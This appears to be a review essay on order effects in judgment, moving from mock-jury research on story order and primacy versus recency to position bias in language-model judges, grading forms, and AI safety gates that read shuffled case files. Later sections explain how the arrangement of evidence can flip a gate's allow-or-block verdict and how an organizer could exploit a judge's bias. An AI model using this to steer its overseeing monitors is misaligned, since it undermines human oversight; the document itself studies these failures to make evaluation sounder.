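The highest and lowest conviction rates are 47 percentage points apart, but neither party at a trial arranges both sides' evidence. When the prosecution switched from witness order to story order, the conviction rate rose by 15 points if the defence used witness order and by 28 if it used story order. When the defence made the same switch, the rate fell by 32 points if the prosecution used witness order and by 19 if it used story order. Each side did better with story order whatever the other side did. When both used it, 59% of jurors convicted, about the same as the 63% when neither did. An organizer who controls the whole file has no opponent and could move the conviction rate by the full 47 points.

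The size of the 47-point difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26 to 68 points if the four groups were about equal (32 or 33 students each). Each student heard only one version, so the experiment did not measure a flip rate directly. But a 47-point shift would require at least 47% of such students to give different verdicts in the two extreme versions, and more if some switched in the opposite direction.

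With a single case, it is also hard to be sure that the stories caused the gain. Moving from witness order to story order changes which sentence comes last in each side's evidence, and a strong final sentence could account for part of the gain. But both sides gained from story order, so both would have to have ended on a stronger sentence by chance. The order of the two sides can't explain the result, because the prosecution always went first.

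The students' ratings only partly fit the model. They rated a side's case as stronger when its evidence came in story order, and the rating also depended on how the other side had arranged its evidence, as expected if jurors compare stories. But students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the other students were. If uniqueness matters, two well-told rival stories should have made them less confident. Pennington and Hastie took the result as further evidence that the strength of the rival story matters, but acknowledged that they hadn't predicted it.

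### One judgment at the end, or many along the way

In the first of three experiments published in 1992, Pennington and Hastie again made stories easier or harder to construct. This changed the verdicts and how strongly evidence about credibility affected them, but participants remembered the evidence equally well in all conditions. Worse memory for evidence presented in witness order therefore can't explain the effect. Pennington and Hastie concluded that the structure of the story connected the arrangement to the verdict. That is a reasonable inference, but jurors might also believe an orderly account more just because it is easier to follow, which would produce the same results.

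The other two experiments varied when participants gave their judgments. Some judged the case once, at the end, and the story model described their judgments better than Bayes' rule or a linear updating model. Others gave a judgment after every block of evidence, and their judgments followed an *anchor-and-adjust* model, a type that includes the belief-adjustment model.

Hogarth and Einhorn's model and the story model can both be right, because people process the same evidence differently depending on when they have to answer. A juror who must give a number after each block of evidence can most easily handle the next block by adjusting that number. A juror who answers only at the end can leave a puzzling fact unresolved until a later one explains it. In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, even a person who answers only at the end combines the evidence into one overall strength, whereas in the story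 model a fact's strength depends on the story it is part of. For example, Johnson's carrying a knife could be a sign of planning in one story and of fear in another.

When the judge gives a running score, the organizer's main concern is which evidence comes last. When the judge answers only once, it matters more whether the evidence follows the order of the story the organizer wants the judge to find. An organizer who also decides when to ask for the verdict can choose which of these effects to use.

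In their chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), Pennington and Hastie suggest that anchor-and-adjust models are adequate when there are only a few independent items and the judge knows in advance what scale to use. They suggest the story model for large bodies of evidence whose parts depend on each other. They expect neither kind of reasoning when an expert recognizes a familiar pattern at once, as doctors do with some routine diagnoses.

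### Which side benefits from going first or last

Most experiments on order in mock trials move strong or one-sided evidence to the beginning or the end without changing the stories. Thibaut and Walker had claimed that recency is pervasive in criminal proceedings. D. C. Pennington, who is not the Pennington of the story model, objected that the earlier experiments hadn't properly simulated courtroom procedure. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, D. C. Pennington (1982) kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of the witnesses and of what each one said. The experiment found primacy, as simulated jurors convicted most often when the strongest witnesses for guilt came first and began with their strongest testimony.

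Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, found the opposite. They were interested in a difference between American criminal trials, where the prosecution speaks last, and German ones, where the defendant does. Their participants read about Hans, whose employer accused him of stealing money from a safe. Only a few people knew the access code, a confident eyewitness placed Hans at the scene, and someone had seen a car there of the same uncommon type as his. In his favour, someone saw him shortly afterwards in a place that was hard to reach in that time. Each piece of evidence appeared on a screen once, and participants couldn't go back to it.

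In the second of two studies, 332 people saw the incriminating evidence first, the exonerating evidence first, or a mixture. About half of them also gave a provisional verdict midway. The researchers' regression implies these percentages of final guilty verdicts:

| Order of the evidence | No provisional verdict | Provisional verdict midway |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first, exonerating last | 28% | 33% |
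| Mixed | 41% | 45% |
| Exonerating first, incriminating last | 55% | 58% |

Evidence presented last had more influence, and results for the extreme orders differed by 25 to 27 points. An earlier study with 221 people compared only the first two orders. In that study, the estimated probability of guilt was lower when the exonerating evidence came last, but the difference in verdicts was too small to be statistically significant by itself.

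The provisional verdicts show how this happened. Halfway through, 61% of those who had started with the incriminating evidence leaned towards guilty, compared with 12% of those who had started with the exonerating evidence. After hearing the rest, the groups passed each other and ended at 33% and 58% respectively, when they should only have moved closer together. Engel and colleagues describe this as people correcting for the bias in their first impression, and conclude that courts needn't worry about judges who form provisional views. But the correction went too far, leaving a gap about as large as the one among people who weren't asked for a provisional view. The contrast effect in the belief-adjustment model would produce this kind of overshoot.

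Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* (2022) calls the findings of Engel and colleagues, by then published in a journal, surprising. Trial lawyers might have expected primacy, meaning that what jurors hear first influences them most. The article explains the usual reasoning: if jurors adopt the story in the opening statement, they will accept later facts that fit it and explain away the others.

Engel and colleagues also measured whether people reinterpreted the evidence to fit their conclusion. Participants rated each kind of evidence beforehand in everyday scenarios, such as how strongly a confident eyewitness shows that a particular colleague brought flowers to the office. They rated it again after their verdict on Hans, and the ratings had moved towards that verdict by 4% to 5% of the scale. People did reinterpret the facts to make them cohere, but they did so equally in every order, and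 the side that went first gained no advantage from it.

The evidence for the title's recommendation is weaker than the evidence for the order effect. The researchers calculated that the probability of guilt in the first study's version of the case was above 99.9%. Participants' estimates averaged less than 65% in both orders, and were further from the calculated answer when the exonerating evidence came last. The recommendation makes sense if wrongful convictions are much worse than wrongful acquittals, but the experiment doesn't show that this order makes verdicts more accurate.

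The studies by D. C. Pennington and by Engel and colleagues varied different things, which may explain some of the conflict. Pennington put strong witnesses ahead of weaker ones within a simulated trial. Engel and colleagues swapped the order of the blocks of evidence for and against a defendant, using a dozen short items with little narrative to connect them. A side could gain both from calling its best witness first and from presenting its case last.

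The timing of the judgment explains some of the other findings that Engel and colleagues review. Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) found recency whenever people judged the probability of guilt after each new item. When people judged once at the end, recency appeared only if they had also received background information. However, Stone (1969) found clear primacy after asking mock jurors for tentative verdicts along the way, which should have produced recency. Kassin, Reddy and colleagues (1990) found that the direction of the effect depends on the juror. They showed people an ambiguous piece of evidence, with one side's explanation either before or after it. The explanation influenced people who enjoy effortful thinking more when it came before the evidence, and other people more when it came after.

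Recency is the more common finding in mock trials, but there are too many exceptions for a lawyer to rely on it in a new case.

### Whether deliberation helps

All these results concern individual verdicts, but real jurors discuss the case before they decide. *Jury decision making and the Story Model* (Reardon, 2008) tested whether discussion changes the effect of story order. Students and community members watched a videotaped trial, wrote down what they thought had happened and judged the defendant's guilt. They then deliberated for about half an hour and answered again. Some groups used a *verdict-driven* style, which organizes the discussion around the possible verdicts and usually starts with a vote. Others used an *evidence-driven* style, in which jurors go through the evidence before settling on a verdict.

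The arrangement that led to the more consistent stories in favour of the prosecution depended on both the style and the sample:

| | Verdict-driven deliberation | Evidence-driven deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| **Students** | Prosecution in story order | Defence in story order |
| **Community members** | Defence in story order | Prosecution in story order |

In two of the four cells, the prosecution's story was more consistent when the defense used story order, which the story model doesn't predict. Reardon found some support for the idea that order and deliberation affect judgments of guilt through the consistency of the story. But the pattern reversed completely between students and other adults, so it should be replicated before anyone relies on it. It is not evidence that deliberation reliably removes the effect of order.

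Group decisions could enlarge the effect of order. In about 90% of trials, the jury's verdict is the one that most jurors favoured before the discussion began, according to Bornstein and Greene, in *Jury Decision Making*. Suppose twelve jurors form their views independently, with the conviction rates from the extreme versions of the Johnson trial. If each has a 78% chance of favouring guilty, a majority favours it in 97% of juries, but if each has a 31% chance, a majority favours it in only 5%. The 47-point gap between individual jurors becomes a 92-point gap between initial majorities. The calculation is crude, but it shows why adding judges doesn't help if they have all seen the evidence in the same order.

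Some features of deliberation work against the effect of evidence order. Bornstein and Greene report that jurors mostly stay with the relevant evidence and remember it well collectively, so one juror can supply a link that the others missed. Minority jurors seem to give in only when discussion persuades them. Juries are also more lenient than individual jurors, which would reduce convictions under any order but not necessarily the difference between orders. Troop (2023), in *Jury Decision-Making*, points out that the story model's own proponents admit it explains little about how a group reaches a verdict.

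### Students, short recordings and professional judges

The Johnson experiment left out much of what happens at a trial. Its recording went straight from the evidence to the judge's instructions. In court, a prosecutor whose witnesses appear out of sequence can still tell the story in an opening statement and again at the end. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008), a review of this research, reports that an opening statement which previews a story makes the matching verdict more likely. Such speeches could make up for a bad witness order, so the experiment may overstate the effect of order in court. But jurors can mentally rearrange 100 sentences much more easily than weeks of testimony, so a long trial might leave them more dependent on whoever organizes the evidence for them.

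The Johnson case was also fairly evenly balanced, with conviction rates around 60% when both sides used the same order. Order is less likely to change the verdict in a case that nearly everyone decides the same way. Bornstein and Greene note that the substantive evidence is the strongest influence on jurors' verdicts, and that cases which reach a jury tend to be close because the parties settle or drop the clear ones. The large order effects may therefore be realistic for disputed trials but misleading for routine cases, most of which have an obvious answer.

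Most participants were students, but this matters less than one might expect for the claim that jurors build stories. The interview study used people from jury pools, and Hastie and Pennington report that nearly all the citizens they studied reasoned by explanation. Students may do so less consistently. Hastie reports that when 20 students thought aloud about civil cases, 15 relied mainly on a chronological narrative, three worked through the legal conditions, and two did neither. The sample could matter a great deal for the effect of order, since Reardon's students and community members showed opposite patterns.

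The narrow range of cases is a bigger problem. The 1986 interviews and the 1988 experiment both used the Johnson trial. Hastie later extended the work to four civil cases with people from the Denver area, but that study described how they reasoned and didn't vary the order of evidence. Hastie and Pennington also say they hadn't studied cases that provoke strong prejudice or emotion. Engel and colleagues replicated their own recency effect, again with one case and similar participants. The recency effect in the case of Hans and the gain from story order in the Johnson trial are both credible, but neither effect size is a good estimate for another case.

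The trial of O. J. Simpson shows that presenting evidence as a story in chronological order does not guarantee a verdict. The prosecution told a single chronological story and used a timeline in its closing argument. The defence offered several accounts, including an innocent evening at home, drug-related killers, a racist detective who planted blood and careless laboratory work. The jury acquitted. Hastie and Pennington explain this partly by jurors' different experiences of the police, which made a story of police misconduct more plausible to some than to others. They argue that their model would have predicted the verdict given the right information about the jurors and the evidence. That may be true, but the model could have explained either verdict afterwards, so explaining this one gives it little support.

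There is much less evidence about how order affects professional judges than about how it affects jurors. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington describe a pilot study in which four trial judges responded to two of the trials that mock jurors had heard. Like the jurors, the judges summarized the evidence as stories. Because they already knew the law, they looked for the facts that would decide between verdicts. They also spent more time than jurors on the credibility of witnesses and on the steps between evidence and conclusion. They often compared a story with an earlier case instead of checking it against a list of legal conditions. For example, classing the case as "a typical barroom brawl" ruled out first-degree murder. These habits might make a judge less dependent on the order of the testimony, but the pilot study didn't vary the order.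 An arrangement that makes the case resemble the wrong precedent could also mislead a judge who looks for a match.

Bornstein and Greene report that judges agree with juries' verdicts in roughly 75% to 80% of cases. But the judge and jury in each case hear the evidence in the same order, so their agreement doesn't show that either group is immune to order effects.

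## Swapping two answers shown to a language-model judge

Most experiments with jurors compare different people, but a language model keeps no memory between separate requests, so the same judge can see a case in both orders. In the basic test, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one, then repeats the task with the answers swapped.

In an early study, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 queries with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. They could make Vicuna-13B win on 66 of the 80 by choosing which answer ChatGPT saw first.

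In a study with 15 judges, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 evaluations, Shi and colleagues also repeated identical prompts to separate the effect of position from chance. According to a summary in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025), most judges gave consistent verdicts when the same prompt was repeated, but sensitivity to position varied widely between judges and tasks.

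A judge can repeat its verdicts reliably and still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges with the randomness in their answers set to zero. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, 0.992 out of 1. It also had the largest position bias, as its share of verdicts for one position was 19 percentage points from one half.

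### Two results that seem to conflict

Lukassen and colleagues ran the swap test on 439 questions, ranging from code to role play, from public datasets. Each question came with two answers, one of which the dataset marks as preferred. The judges had to pick one answer and were told to ignore the order.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by the swap | Verdicts changed by a repeat | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
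| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 4% | 37 points |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 26% | 5% | 21 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 9% | 6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 4% | 3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 3% | 1 point |

For the five 2026 judges, swapping the answers changed at most about 6 verdicts in 100 beyond the repeat baseline, although the 95% interval for Qwen3.8-27B extends to 10. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that position bias has "almost disappeared" from current LLM judges.

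Lech Mazur's LLM Position Bias Benchmark gives the opposite impression. The judge compares two lightly edited versions of the same story, then again in reverse order. Across 36 models and 193 pairs of stories, the median flip rate is 41.3%. Claude Fable 5's rate is 27.3%. When @LechMazur (2026) announced the first results in April, the median was 45% and GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 66%.

Part of the gap comes from the baseline. Mazur's figures are raw flip rates, so they should be compared with the 4% to 15% in the table's first column of results, not with the excess. The choice of baseline matters a lot for judges whose verdicts often change on a repeat. Lukassen and colleagues also tested Clef, a model built on Qwen3.8-27B that returns a probability for each answer and writes no text. The swap changed 13.9% of Clef's verdicts and 14.8% of Qwen's. But Clef's verdicts never changed on a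 repeat, while Qwen's sometimes did, so the excess was 14 points for Clef and only 6 for Qwen.

Chance could also account for many of the flips on Mazur's stories. Suppose a judge ignores the order and picks version A with probability *p* each time. It will give different verdicts in the two orders with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. The median flip rate of 41.3% is below that limit, but GPT-5.4's 66% is above it, so chance alone probably doesn't explain GPT-5.4's rate.

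The two experiments also treat ties differently. Mazur leaves out undecided pairs and counts flips only among the "decisive" ones, which raises the rate. If a judge is undecided on 40 pairs out of 100 and flips on 24, it flips on 24% of all pairs but 40% of the decisive ones. The judges in the other experiment had no tie option, which should have produced extra flips whenever the two answers seemed equally good to them. They still flipped on only 4% to 15% of pairs, so ties can't explain why that result is so low.

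The biggest remaining difference is in the texts being compared. Two light edits of one story are nearly equal in quality, but a preferred and a rejected answer to a question often differ in ways that a capable judge can see.

### Position mostly decides close calls

A simple model shows how both results could be right. Suppose the judge favours answer A by an amount *d*, and whichever answer comes first by an amount *b* on the same scale. Its total preference for A is then *d* + *b* when A comes first and *d* − *b* when B does. The verdict flips only if *d* is smaller than *b*, ignoring their signs. A judge with the same *b* throughout could therefore flip on 40% of nearly identical stories, where *d* tends to be small, and on 5% of ordinary answers.

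Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, provide the most direct test, because they compared close and distant pairs with the same judge and the same task. One of their two collections has 200 school texts that teachers had compared for how easy they are to understand. The other has 200 student essays with human marks. These are the flip rates for the quarter of pairs that humans rated closest together and the quarter they rated furthest apart:

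| Judge | School texts, closest | School texts, furthest | Essays, closest | Essays, furthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 4% | 38% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28% | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 27% | 3% | 23% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43% | 4% | 22% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91% | 54% | 81% | 47% |

On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini's two rates differ by nearly as much as Mazur's median and the current judges above. But closeness doesn't fully explain the flips, because Gemma-3-4B flipped on about half of even the most distant pairs. For a weak enough judge, position can outweigh a clear difference.

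A judge's confidence is another measure of how close two answers are. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 judges on 1,850 pairs in both orders. JEV, a commercial model of the same type as Clef, flipped on 46% of the pairs where its confidence was below 0.6. The rate was 22% between 0.6 and 0.7, 10% between 0.7 and 0.8, and 1.5% between 0.8 and 0.9. Above 0.9, only 3 of 1,293 pairs flipped. GPT-6 had 23 flips in which both replies were valid, all at a confidence below 0.9. But 70% of Qwen3.5's flips and 64% of Gemini 3 Flash's came at 0.9 or more, so a judge's stated confidence does not always show which verdicts depend on the order.

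Other swap tests fit this pattern. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found its position effects in deliberately close pairs, which it presents as a stress test. The two answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when scored separately. Lukassen and colleagues found something similar when they pooled several irrelevant changes, including the swap, for models like Clef and JEV. Among the preference pairs, verdicts flipped most often when GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo had written the two answers. The odds of a flip were 60% lower when one answer was tested code and the other was code from an open model.

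Labruna and colleagues manipulated uncertainty directly. They asked five models to choose between two answers to each of 7,609 Italian reading questions. In the easiest version, the models chose between a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and could read the passage containing the right answer. In the middle version, they had the same choice without the passage. In the hardest version, both answers were irrelevant to the question, and one was designated the target in place of a right answer. A model's net position bias is the difference between its accuracy with the target first and its accuracy with the target second. Ignoring direction, the median difference was 2 percentage points in the easiest version, 12 in the middle one and 35 in the hardest.

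This is good evidence that position matters more when the content gives less guidance. But three versions with no common scale of uncertainty can't establish Labruna and colleagues' claim that the bias grows exponentially. The hardest version is also an odd test of judgment, because neither option deserved to win and some models often failed to give a valid answer.

*Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) tested four models on multiple-choice exam questions from five subjects, with the options in every possible order. Position bias was statistically detectable only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models got so many questions right that too little variation remained to measure bias. Tamba therefore interprets the absence of detectable bias in the strongest models as "not measurable, not unbiased". Below about 60%, other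 effects of difficulty obscured any position bias, so the study is better evidence of when bias can be measured than of whether it keeps growing with uncertainty.

A similar ceiling applies to pairs of answers. Since every flip includes one wrong verdict, a judge whose accuracy over both orders is *a* can have a flip rate of at most 2(1 − *a*), which is 10% for a judge that is right 95% of the time. But this ceiling doesn't explain the low flip rates of current judges on the 439 preference pairs. They agreed with the datasets' preferences on only 72% to 80% of the original prompts, which would put the ceiling at 40% or higher. Those judges apparently preferred the same answer in both orders for most pairs, including many where they disagreed with the dataset.

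### Which position gains

How close two answers are affects how often position decides the verdict, but it doesn't determine which position the judge favours. In Brocai and Becker's tests, 97% of GPT-5.4-mini's flips favoured the first text on the school texts, and 97% favoured the second on the student essays. Both Ministral models showed much the same reversal between tasks, while both Gemma models favoured the first text on both.

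Other results also suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second of two texts on SummEval, a collection of summaries. Of the 908 cases in which its verdict depended on the order, it chose whichever text came second in both orders in 794, and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral on the same collection. Yet when Norman and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on chat answers, its share of verdicts for one position was only 4 percentage points from half.

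Which position a judge favours may depend on the type of text. When Labruna and colleagues showed five models pairs of Reddit replies and asked which was more persuasive, all five favoured the second reply. Gemma-3-12B picked the reply that humans had chosen 30% of the time when it came first and 82% when it came second. When the same models compared ordinary answers to questions, four of the five favoured the first. The researchers suggest that models may have learned from online discussions that a stronger argument often follows a weaker one. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

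An organizer who wants to exploit a judge's bias would therefore need to test the judge on the task at hand. A tester who pools results from different tasks might miss the bias, because opposite preferences can cancel out.

### Do flips on close pairs matter?

If position mostly decides between answers of nearly equal quality, the damage might be small. Brocai and Becker make this argument for rankings, where the aim is to order many texts or models by comparing them in pairs. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength θ and sets the probability that item *i* beats item *j* at

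P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

If the strengths of two items differ by 0.2, the stronger item should win 55% of the time. The opposite verdict is almost as likely and gives little information about either item. If the strengths differ by 3, the stronger item should win 95% of the time, and the opposite verdict is 20 times less likely than the expected one. Flipped verdicts should therefore harm the ranking much more when the two strengths are far apart.

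The results mostly bear this out. Gemma-3-4B flipped on 78% of all school-text pairs, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano flipped on only 22%, and its correlation was barely higher, at 0.69. Across 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on the most distant pairs predicted ranking accuracy well (a correlation of 0.90), while consistency on the closest pairs did not (0.25, which could easily be due to chance). These rankings used both orders of every pair and counted a flip as a tie. The argument is weaker for someone who shows each pair only once, especially if one competitor always comes first.

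It is also weaker at the top of a leaderboard, where the leading models are often close in quality. *OSCAR* (2026) adds a term for position to the Bradley–Terry model and reports that this changes which model tops a leaderboard. Leaving the term out can also make a judge seem less sensitive to quality than it is. In one worked example, a judge with a true sensitivity of 1 appears to have a sensitivity of 0.528.

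Averaging over many comparisons protects a ranking from flipped verdicts, but it doesn't help when a decision depends on one comparison. Lukassen and colleagues note that every flip counts when a single verdict decides whether to filter something out or which answer to reward.

### The order of scores on a grading form

Many LLM judges score one answer at a time, so there is no second answer to swap. But the judge usually chooses its score from a list of options, such as "1: mostly wrong" to "5: fully correct", and the order of that list can vary. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats this choice as a multiple-choice question and describes a test that puts each score at each position equally often, to separate a preference for a position from a preference for a score.

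All six judges in the study had a statistically significant position bias on this test, across four datasets, and the pattern differed between models. When one form asked about several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. Switching from comparisons to individual scores therefore doesn't remove order effects. It gives whoever designs the grading form some influence over the verdict, even if that person never sees the work.

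### When the judge can't tell good work from bad

Swapping two answers can easily change the verdict when they seem close in quality to the judge, even if one is right and the other is wrong. A specialist may see an obvious gap between a sound proof and one with a subtle error, while a beginner finds both equally convincing, so the beginner's verdict is easier to change by swapping them.

The effect of swapping two answers depends heavily on the judge. Li and colleagues gave three judges the same 350 difficult pairs of answers from JudgeBench, which covers areas such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. Each pair had a correct answer. GPT-6 changed its verdict after the swap on 0.9% of the pairs, JEV on 11.1% and GPT-4.1 mini on about 28%. GPT-4.1 mini chose whichever answer came first on 83 pairs and whichever came second on 16. Someone who knew how it would react could have picked the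 winner of those 99 comparisons by setting the order.

Norman and colleagues tested the same judges on JudgeBench and on MT-Bench, an easier set of chat answers. The median rate at which swapping the answers flipped a judge's verdict rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 8% to 25%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. Harder material apparently increases the effect of position only for judges that struggle with it.

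This is a problem for scalable oversight, where the judge is by design weaker than the system it supervises. The argument that flips on close pairs do little harm holds only if the answers really are close. A weak judge may be unable to tell a safe plan from a dangerous one, and then a flip is as harmful as any other wrong verdict. Current models' low flip rates on ordinary answers are therefore weak evidence of how they would judge work beyond their ability.

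A low flip rate doesn't show that the judge can tell which answer is better. Li and colleagues tested JEV on pairs in which the worse answer had the more elaborate style. Its accuracy was 77%, compared with 85% when the styles matched, but its flip rate was 9.6%, little more than the 8.5% across all the pairs in that test, because the style misled JEV in both orders. In another test, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 had to say, without reference text, whether general responses contained false claims. They agreed with the human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, close to chance, yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96.

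## Reordering the evidence in a case file read by a language model

A case file usually has far too many possible orders to test them all, so researchers shuffle it a few times and count how often the verdict changes. The judge also has to combine policies, messages or test results into one decision. In the swap test, it only compares two finished answers, and a tester can try both orders.

### Seven judges rule on 98 proposed actions

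Bounite and Iklassov ran this test on gates, the LLM judges that allow an AI agent's proposed action, ask a human, or block it. They took 98 proposed actions from a benchmark for conversational agents, without looking at how the conversations turned out.

For each action, every judge read the case file in its standard order and then in six to ten random orders, with identical content. The shuffle moved whole parts of the file, such as the policy or the conversation, but kept the conversation's turns in sequence because their order is part of its meaning. The researchers also resubmitted the unchanged standard version to get a repeat baseline.

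| Judge | Orders tested | Cases where the verdict differed between orders | Cases where it differed between identical repeats | Chance that two random orders disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 | 7% | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 17% | 0% | 7% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 9 | 26% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11 | 65% | 0% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11 | 89% | 2% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 90% | 0% | 39% |
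| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 11 | 91% | 0% | 39% |

Six of the seven judges changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the cases when the evidence was reordered, and almost never did so when the file stayed the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most stable, at 7%, but it was tested on only seven orders because it cost more to run. On those seven orders, the other judges changed their decision on 13% to 85% of the cases, so Gemini was still the most stable, but by less than the table suggests. With only 98 cases, its true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

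The last column is comparable to the swap tests because it also comes from two orders at a time. Two models appear in both studies. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped two answers, the excess over the repeat baseline was 6 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 1 point for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With shuffled case files, it was about 7 and 2 points. The tasks have little in common, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but neither model seems much more sensitive to order when it reads a file.

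Verdicts on some cases were badly unstable even though the pairwise disagreement rates were small. Qwen3.8-27B gave mixed verdicts on 17% of the cases. Two random orders disagreed on 7% of all cases, so they disagreed about 40% of the time on the mixed ones. If just one random order in ten had produced a different verdict, that figure would have been 20%. The verdicts in these cases therefore depended on the order, and one odd shuffle can't explain them.

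For the three most stable judges, every mixed case included both "allow" and "block", and none included "ask". A judge that hardly ever answers "ask" will switch between "allow" and "block" even on close cases, so this pattern isn't quite enough to show that the changes extend beyond borderline cases, as Bounite and Iklassov take it to. The practical consequence is the same, though, because nobody is warned that the case was close. Three of the weaker judges moved mostly between "allow" and "ask", and "ask" at least brings in a person.

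Refusals were much less stable than approvals. In the standard order, Qwen3.8-27B allowed 93 of the actions and withheld permission for five. It changed its verdict under some other order on 13 of the 93 approvals and four of the five refusals. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on five of 92 approvals and two of six refusals. Refusals are the main reason to have a gate, and an overall flip rate would hide how unstable they are. However, both models refused very few actions. The 98 cases also come without correct answers, so some of the unstable refusals may have been mistakes.

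### The noninterference requirement

Bounite and Iklassov propose a standard that a gate should meet, which they call *decision noninterference*. Let *n* and *n′* be any two settings of the details that should not matter, such as two orders of the same file. Then for every case *c*:

P(verdict | c, n) = P(verdict | c, n′)

The name comes from computer security, where noninterference means that an untrusted input cannot influence an output that others rely on. The order of the file is an untrusted input because the requester sets it.

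If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, one changed verdict is enough to show a violation. Otherwise, the tester has to compare how often each verdict occurs over many runs. Testing can't prove that a judge meets the standard for orders the tester never tried.

Deciding which details belong on the list is the hard part. Bounite and Iklassov count a detail as free of content if the claim under test doesn't mention it and it carries no information about the system under test, so the answer depends on the claim. For example, the order of an agent's tools shouldn't matter to a claim that the agent is safe with a given set of tools. But if a product always lists its tools in one fixed order, that order is part of the claim that the product is safe.

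The standard is stricter than Bayes' rule in one respect. As the footage example showed, a judge can sometimes learn something from an order that an informed party chose, but a gate that meets the standard would ignore that information. This seems a sensible trade-off, because a judge that draws conclusions from the order lets the requester influence its verdict.

Like a low flip rate, noninterference shows only that a judge is consistent. A gate that blocks every request meets the standard perfectly.

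### Shuffling the evidence for a factual claim

Testing whether shuffling makes a judge more or less accurate requires cases with known answers. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used 300 real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had already ruled on. For each claim, they prepared a fixed packet of at least eight short passages. Some were answers that annotators had collected about that claim, and the rest were written for other claims on similar topics. The judge, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, had to label each claim as supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence, or impossible to settle on the information given.

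The judge read each packet in five shuffled orders. All five verdicts agreed on 200 of the 300 claims, so the order changed the label on a third of them. The majority verdict was right on 196 claims, and a single reading was right on 186. The majority alone was right on 17 claims, and the single reading alone on seven. Up to four of those 17 may have nothing to do with order, because four of the single readings produced no usable reply and counted as wrong.

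The figure of 24 claims, or 8%, understates how often the label changed, because it leaves out switches from one wrong label to another, and the majority over five orders hides any change that affects only one or two of them. In an earlier round with 100 claims and passages retrieved from web pages, Pavlíček and colleagues found that reordering alone changed the correctness of ten verdicts, six in one direction and four in the other. They treat this as the noise level of their experiment. A new method's three-point gain over the old one has to be compared with the 8% to 10% of results that change through reordering alone.

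One of Bounite and Iklassov's seven judges was Qwen3.5-9B, which Pavlíček and colleagues also tested, though in a compressed copy. On the gate files, two random orders disagreed 47% of the time. On the fact-checking packets, the five verdicts differed for a third of the claims. For each of those claims, 40% of the pairs of verdicts conflict if four of the five agree, and 90% conflict if the five split as widely as four labels allow, so the overall disagreement rate must be between 13% and 30%. The same model can therefore be much more sensitive to order in one kind of file than in another, which makes a flip rate from one kind a poor guide to another. This is possibly because the passages in a fact-checking packet are short and alike, whereas reordering a gate file moves a whole policy or conversation at a time, but nobody has tested this directly.

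### How far one finding moves a belief

A verdict can stay the same while the judge's confidence changes. The position probe in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, which found primacy in four models, measured these smaller shifts. The models read ten experimental results and gave the probability of a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug lowers a gene's activity in one type of cancer cell. One result strongly supported the hypothesis, and the others were neutral filler.

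The researchers compared the belief when the strong result came first with the average when it came fourth, seventh or tenth, for 256 hypotheses in each of three fields of biology. They report the difference in *decibans*, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two odds. One deciban multiplies the odds by 1.26. The last column of this table converts each shift for a model that would say 50% when the result comes later:

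| Model | Shift when the result comes first (decibans) | A belief of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, answering at once | +0.69 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | +0.20 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, answering at once | +0.18 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 48.4% |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | −0.27 | 48.4% |

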